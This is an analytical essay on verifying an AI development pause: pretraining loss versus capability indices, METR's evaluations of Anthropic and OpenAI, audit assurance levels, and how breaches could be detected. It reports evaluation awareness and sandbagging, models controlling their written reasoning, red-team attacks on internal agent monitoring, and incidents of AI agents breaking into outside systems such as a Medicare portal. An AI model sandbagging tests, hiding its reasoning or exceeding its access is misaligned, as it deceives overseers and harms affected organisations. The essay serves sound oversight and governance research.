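OpenAI's chief scientist prefers to measure progress by pretraining loss, which is measured before reinforcement learning begins. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over text the model has not seen, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed loss as a common measure. It is attractive because a single number reflects very broad ability, does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

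Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732, and at the recent rate a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

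Kaplan was replying to this proposal, and his best evidence against it comes from OpenAI's models. The table combines OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's index, both as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

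A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. The difference came from reinforcement learning, and loss does not measure those gains. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart.

Developers can also easily make loss worse on purpose. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a second training objective, and still end up with an equally useful model after reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. The paper suggests having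 auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out hidden abilities.

Comparing companies is a smaller difficulty. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. A third party could correct for this by measuring loss per character on one shared dataset. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of pacing, but they support the limit despite its faults, as a first standard that developers could improve. They worry more that better training methods would accumulate unused under the limit, as research ideas would during a waiting period.

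Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements:

- a general capability index, taken after all training is complete;
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how they allocate their compute. Embedded evaluators would check the numbers on unreleased models.

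Kaplan argues that an index is harder to understate than a loss figure, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie. The argument is convincing for a model on sale, since customers can test it themselves. It is weaker for a model that only the company's staff use, because the company could give testers a poor configuration and keep the good one for its researchers. These internal models matter most for recursive self-improvement, so the argument for an index depends on how much the evaluators can see.

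### Thresholds tied to particular dangers

Developers also name particular dangerous abilities in advance and test for them, because a high general score does not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people who have basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

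Such trials measure something close to the real danger, but imprecisely. With 50 people in each group and success rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 18 percentage points. A model could raise novices' success rate from 30% to 45% and the trial might still find no significant effect.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR estimates a doubling, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building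 AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so it does not settle the question.

The cause is also in dispute. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from the same technique a year later, and the second condition might not hold. AI's contribution could still have grown since then, but an index alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

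Developers have sometimes used weaker evidence than this. In February, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue in a risk report (a developer's written assessment of the dangers of its models) that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

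### Why test scores can mislead

Benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that the remaining differences are a poor measure of progress. Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 51% on the example benchmark corresponds to about eight days of progress, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to nearly five months. At that level, a handful of faulty questions could move a model across a threshold or keep it below. An index is more reliable only if someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

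Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark by giving it a lot of practice on similar tasks. If this lifted the score on the example benchmark from 50% to 70%, the model would look almost six months more advanced than it was. One inflated score has little effect on an index of hundreds of scores, but tuning for benchmarks in general would raise them all. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR has suggested Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Companies now want high scores, but under a pause, a company trying to stay below a limit would want low ones, and could lower its scores by leaving out the practice its rivals give.

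A model can itself cause measurement errors if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. If sandbagging lowered a model's score on the example benchmark from 50% to 30%, the model would look almost six months less advanced.

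Anthropic's latest audits show how evaluation awareness can make results hard to interpret. Kaplan published scores for misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better, for four models that went through post-training together. 机器之心 reports them as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the size of the pretrained model increases. Kaplan uses this pattern to argue that a limit on pretraining could backfire by pushing developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, though he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have the lowest misalignment score because it was best at noticing the audit, rather than because it behaves best.

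Testers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, but this reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning grows as loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to keep rising. These results make it harder to rule out that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, though none of them shows a model doing so.

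One way to check a model's test results is to compare them with its daily work. If a model fails a programming exercise but routinely solves harder problems for the company's engineers, either the test is flawed or the model did not use its full ability on it. Only someone who can see how the company uses the model internally can make this comparison.

### What a misplaced line costs

Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 on its index in August to 186.3 in November, about 3.5 points a month. At that pace, a limit seven points too low takes effect two months early, so the company stops work on models that are not yet dangerous and could lose most of its lead over rivals. If the limit is seven points too high, staff can spend two months using a dangerous model to build a stronger one.

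Setting the compute threshold too high would also weaken international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN fears that if smaller clusters are enough to train a dangerous model, unmonitored projects could become dangerous much sooner than the agreements assume. Another commenter in the thread concluded that a pause could not last as long. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would mean monitoring many more companies.

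Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same choice in deciding which research a compute cap should restrict. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI development. But they reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does as a capabilities activity, because it would leave no room for safety research or for outsiders to use the models.

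Their preference is sensible when a missed model could cause catastrophic harm, and a rule can make it less burdensome to follow. The rule could use a low compute threshold, or a company's total research spending, only to select which models must be tested. The index and the tests for particular dangers would then determine which of those models are subject to a pause. A harmless model above the low compute threshold would be delayed some days for testing rather than months for a pause.

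## What outside evaluators see and have found

Usually only the developer has the information a verifier needs to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, or whether staff are using a model they should have set aside. The developer also decides how much of that information to share. METR has worked with several companies since 2025 on quite different terms, which heavily affected what it could conclude.

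### From public documents to internal systems

A careful reader of a developer's published documents can find flaws in the argument but has to take the facts on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left cyber risks out of its core threats. He also thought Anthropic had in effect conceded some of his objections without changing its conclusions.

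A document review goes further because the developer gives reviewers material that the public does not get. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. By the spring of 2026, METR also had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a published report. A reviewer with this material can catch errors, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", but still depends on what the company has written down or chooses to say.

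That dependence affected METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Testing a finished model gives an evaluator evidence that the company did not write. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR could examine the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public report omitted details of the checklist and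 some longer extracts of reasoning, but Sato, who works at METR, said none of this had affected the conclusions.

A test like this supports a conclusion about one model, in the settings the evaluator tried. It can't reveal whether staff are already using a stronger model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that came closer to checking this. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. All four companies let METR test internal models, see the models' reasoning, and review non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. Developers could keep using such models internally during a pause on release. However, the assessment covered only four weeks, and a developer could have trained a better model soon after.

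Evaluators have also tested developers' own safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies did not know about these weaknesses, so no set of documents could have revealed them. This matters for pauses because a verifier who relies on a company's monitoring logs to show that nobody used a model is relying on the same kind of system.

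### Audits and their levels of assurance

None of these exercises covered a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company-wide audit would take. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which an independent third party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper has authors from 27 organisations, including METR.

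They want to audit companies, not just models, to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might examine only the best-behaved of a company's dozens of systems. In a pause, this could mean confirming that the final version of a model was idle while researchers worked with an earlier checkpoint. An auditor might also check a system whose settings later change. For example, the auditor might confirm on the second day of a 14-day wait that researchers had no access to the new model, and the company could restore access on the third. Safe components can also add up to an unsafe system. A company with a well-protected public product may leave its model weights easy to steal, and a thief could use the model during the pause.

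Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They estimate the costs only loosely and give a single figure for the top two levels.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with and without safeguards | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
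| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, compute records, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
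| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 would be a large improvement for most safety questions. An auditor at that level can repeat a company's tests, read the records of a release decision and find out whether staff followed the policy. AAL-2 is much less useful against a company that wants to break a pause, because it rests on the assumption that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. It cannot detect a hidden training run, so someone who wants to know whether a rival is secretly training a model needs at least AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

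In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. The methods needed to verify a pause are therefore not ready yet, except where the parties already trust one another not to cheat.

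### Anthropic's terms for METR

The arrangement closest to standing access began in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic hopes to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The announcement followed both Amodei's September call for stronger outside assessment and an agreement with the White House in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

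EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may be more useful than the equipment, because evaluators who talk to staff every day can learn about projects that nobody thought to mention and whose documents they wouldn't have known to request.

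METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Сизов gives the examples of customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege, and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

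But EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. If METR disagrees, it can say so publicly, but the passage stays out. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over auditors' access, which would also help with disputes over redactions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. METR's staff have similar access, but they lack the examiners' authority because they are there by agreement and don't work for a regulator.

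The company hardware protects Anthropic's secrets, which is a real concern. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company can in principle monitor its own laptops, and Brundage and colleagues want the developer to be unable to observe an auditor's tests. They mention PySyft, software that protects both sides, as a technical solution. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in production.

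Anthropic's two other evaluators are SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how it divides its computing power. Spreading this work makes sense because METR's expertise is in what AI agents can do, not in virology or corporate controls. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining evaluators in this way, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole assessment. Without a lead auditor, each evaluator could report favourably on its own part without anyone examining how the parts fit together.

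### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic so far began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a person-year over the eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material also included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model.

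METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, bases its main measurement on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Mowshowitz notes that with only the released models, a sceptic could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at its old pace. The internal models' scores rule this out. As Anthropic added more internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier model report to about 1.9. An outsider limited to public models could have missed an acceleration already under way.

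The uncertainty is still considerable. If the analysis includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the project reached the overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving about twice as fast, which suggests that some did not share it.

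The finding is also narrower than the headlines suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that nobody knows how well that progress carries over to more complex real-world work. He adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

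METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This is easy to misread as a claim that AI does 80% of the research, or that it has nearly doubled Anthropic's speed. Let r be the present rate of progress, with the old rate as 1, and let a be the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without that contribution, progress would run at r − a(r − 1), so AI multiplies the rate by

r / (r − a(r − 1)).

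With r = 1.9 and a = 0.8, this is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table shows how much the answer varies across METR's confidence interval and with different guesses about AI's share.

| Present rate (old rate = 1) | AI's share 60% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These factors somewhat understate AI's total contribution, because AI was already giving some help before October 2025. But they show that Anthropic's progress could have doubled without AI having caused the doubling. Whether a company has crossed a line can therefore depend on whether the rule refers to any doubling of progress or only to one caused by AI.

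### Checking the August risk report

On the day it published the assessment, METR released a review of how Anthropic had described its own acceleration in August. Enforcing a threshold would require the same kind of check, in which an outsider with access tests the company's statement of where it stands against its records.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which METR calls an early warning threshold, is tied to a doubling of the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software.

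The version that Anthropic gave METR was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

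METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic has since moved closer to that view, but its November statement to investors still put the crossing in the near future.

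Anthropic's public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which a reader needed to know about to decide whether extra precautions should begin. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress a year at the old pace, far less than anyone can measure. If crossing the threshold started a pause, a company could avoid it for months by reporting the lower of two equally defensible numbers. A rule could prevent this by applying as soon as a crossing is plausible, as METR judged it to be here, rather than only when it is more likely than not.

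METR could make the comparison because Anthropic had written down its doubt and shared it. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to find this kind of gap between public claims and internal evidence. Anthropic deserves considerable credit for letting METR find it, since a company that meant to mislead would have left the sentence out of the private version too.

The review was published 113 days after 15 July, so even a 90-day waiting period on a model finished that day would have ended by then. METR may have told Anthropic its view earlier, and it was working on the larger assessment at the same time. Still, a verifier meant to extend a waiting period or block a model would have to reach its conclusions in weeks.

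METR's earlier criticism seems to have been useful. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's February argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up, and by November it was METR's main finding.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. The August case supports her view, since a factor of two is about as definite as claims about AI risk get, and METR could still say only that Anthropic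 had plausibly reached it. Verifying a pause may be easier in this respect, because it involves checking facts, such as whether a researcher used a certain model on a certain day, rather than assessing risk.

### What the redactions leave out

The public cannot reproduce most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

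Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good argument, because if Anthropic has found a way to train models faster, publishing it would help its rivals do the same and undermine any attempt to slow the industry down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, because they can't see the redacted evidence that would settle the question.

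Readers can check part of the argument with the evidence that remains. A critic can examine the AECI scores, as nostalgebraist did with the public index, and argue that reasoning models explain the acceleration better than AI research assistants do, but can't tell whether the missing evidence answers that objection. Readers depend heavily on METR's judgement for the finding that most of the acceleration comes from AI.

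Mowshowitz believes METR is hinting that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to put it together. Someone with all the data might therefore be less sure of the conclusion than Mowshowitz is. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is an important loss because that analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and therefore on how much time a pause would gain.

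Redactions had been less of a problem in METR's earlier work. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, reading the unredacted original and judging Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. In the pilot with four companies, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. The November assessment covered much more sensitive subjects, especially how Anthropic trains its models. A verifier of a research pause would need the same information, so it should expect the same conflict.

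The terms Anthropic announced in October ought to help because they limit redactions to narrow categories, whereas in the November assessment Anthropic could remove anything non-public. But Anthropic's examples of these categories include information about model architectures, and it alone decides what the categories cover, so the change could be small. A report that METR produces entirely under the new terms will be a better test.

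Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of an audit and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators could then act on evidence that the company's competitors never see. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they suggest that the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. METR could not do this in November, because it had seen the evidence and was only unable to publish it.

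### What other developers allow

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Its access has varied considerably between companies. The table covers the access that METR's staff have described publicly.

| Developer | Access | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unpublished passages of reports, written answers, interviews | October 2025 to spring 2026 |
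| Anthropic | Internal data on training, compute and staffing; about 15 interviews | August to October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Equipment, workspace and internal tools for six people | Since October 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5's written reasoning and answers to a checklist | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' attack on Hugging Face; six days on site | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Internal monitoring systems, for three weeks | October 2026 |
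| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Internal models with visible reasoning; non-public evidence on agent controls | February to March 2026 |

OpenAI has given outside evaluators access to some very sensitive material, including the record of its worst known incident. But it gave that access through separate projects, each with its own question and end date, and in the Hugging Face case it chose most of what the investigators read. An evaluator who leaves after three weeks can't confirm that a pause held in the fourth week. Anthropic's arrangement avoids this gap if the six people can in fact look wherever they want. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the August to October assessment. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the assessment was near AAL-2 for its records and interviews and below AAL-2 for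 its access to the models.

Under the terms all four companies accepted in the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each, and each could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but none had editorial control. The pilot came closest so far to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. METR learned things about each company that the other three did not know, and it could not pass them on. Companies have good reason to insist on this confidentiality, since Brundage and colleagues warn that secrets may leak between developers who share an auditor. For a joint pause, the auditor would need permission to tell each company at least whether the others are complying.

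The results would also have to be comparable. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. EconoTimes also reports her warning that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has a better harness, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. An evaluator comparing two companies' models under a common limit would have to run both in the same harness and also find out which harness each company's own researchers use.

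## Detecting a breach from people and records

To break a pause, a company's staff have to run a model, write code, spend money and talk to one another. All of this leaves evidence, but who can see it depends on the kind of breach.

### Three ways to break a pause

Suppose a company has finished a model and promised a 75-day pause, the middle of the range Amodei suggests. During the pause, it may not release the model, and its staff may use it only for safety testing.

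The developer could give a few customers early access under a confidentiality agreement. Its server logs would contain requests from outside accounts, its finance department would have invoices or credits, and its sales staff would have exchanged messages with the customers. A verifier has a fair chance of detecting this, because the customers keep their own records, which the developer can't edit. Customers who benefit from the model have little reason to report the early access, but one of their employees might. Outside safety testers leave similar traces, so the verifier would also need a list of the accounts authorised to test the model.

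If the company's own researchers use the paused model, all the evidence stays inside the company. The infrastructure and security teams can see most of it, and evaluators with the access METR now has at Anthropic might too. Because safety staff may use the same model, a verifier would often have to read the prompts and outputs to tell what a session was for. The company could also run the paused model under an old one's name. Registering a hash of the weights, as annawang proposes, would expose a simple renaming, but even a little extra training changes the hash.

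Research that continues under another name is even harder to detect. Suppose the pause also forbids work on the model's successor, and the company continues that work as a "reliability" project. The usage logs look normal because the researchers use only permitted models. The evidence is a mismatch between the project's name and what it consumes or produces. Colleagues may notice this long before an auditor working from a list of projects does.

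Small experiments are especially easy to disguise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips (or their equivalent) to develop. Nobody would notice eight chips in a frontier developer's budget. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger test runs, which are harder to hide.

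| Evidence | Early release to customers | Internal use of the paused model | Research under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Requests from outside accounts | Research staff calling the paused model | Often nothing unusual |
| Code | Access settings for the customers | Changes that the paused model wrote | New training methods in a project with another purpose |
| Budgets | Invoices, credits, server costs | Model costs charged to research teams | Spending too large for the stated purpose |
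| Staff assignments | Sales and support staff serving the customers | People with access who do no safety testing | Specialists in training models moved to a renamed team |
| Messages | Emails with the customers | Tips on using the new model | Plans and results that don't fit the project's name |
| Who could see it | The customers; sales, finance and legal staff | Infrastructure and security staff; embedded evaluators | Colleagues and managers; evaluators who read code and talk to staff |

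### Scher's catalogue

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 28 mechanisms in his paper on how governments could verify an international ban on research that advances frontier AI. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as public warnings from world leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

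He puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects. Whistleblowers need secure and preferably anonymous channels, and if possible a strong incentive to come forward. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors can also seek the same information by interviewing researchers about what they have worked on since the restrictions began. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to conduct interviews. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but Scher would consider adding lie detection because even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next.

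Search warrants are promising because research is hard to do without writing things down, and inspectors could look for notes, files and experiment records. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for short-notice inspections that a state cannot refuse, but no state has ever demanded one. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, trace chip rentals and hiring, and recruit sources. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes were, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

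For declared organisations, Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. Inspectors would not have to see trade secrets, but they would need a way to confirm that the AI had reviewed all the code. The AI would also have to be competent, be hard to trick and have no tendency to sabotage the review.

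Several simpler mechanisms also apply to known companies. Five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. This would take little effort but would not stop a highly competent cheat. Companies could also keep records for inspectors to request and register their research plans in advance. Registration seems particularly useful against forbidden research carried out under another name. Any work missing from the registered plans is already a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove its real purpose.

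Scher judges that whistleblowing, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements would be straightforward to implement, while other mechanisms, especially monitoring chip use, first need a lot of research and development. He does not include automated review, which he thinks is the best approach for known companies, among the straightforward mechanisms. He does include intelligence gathering, but a private verifier such as METR cannot intercept messages or get a search warrant. To check a company's pause today, a private verifier has to work mainly with whistleblowers, interviews, signed statements and the records that the company agrees to show.

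### Incidents disclosed months late

Records are of little use until somebody searches them. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security staff first saw the message the next day.

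OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. It later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

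OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Better searching would shorten only the first part of that delay. If a company broke a 75-day pause on its first day and also took a total of 83 days to report it, the pause would end before the report arrived.

Anthropic took longer to find one of its own incidents. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. This counts in favour of outside evaluators, since staff found the set while assembling material for one, METR.

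Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models.

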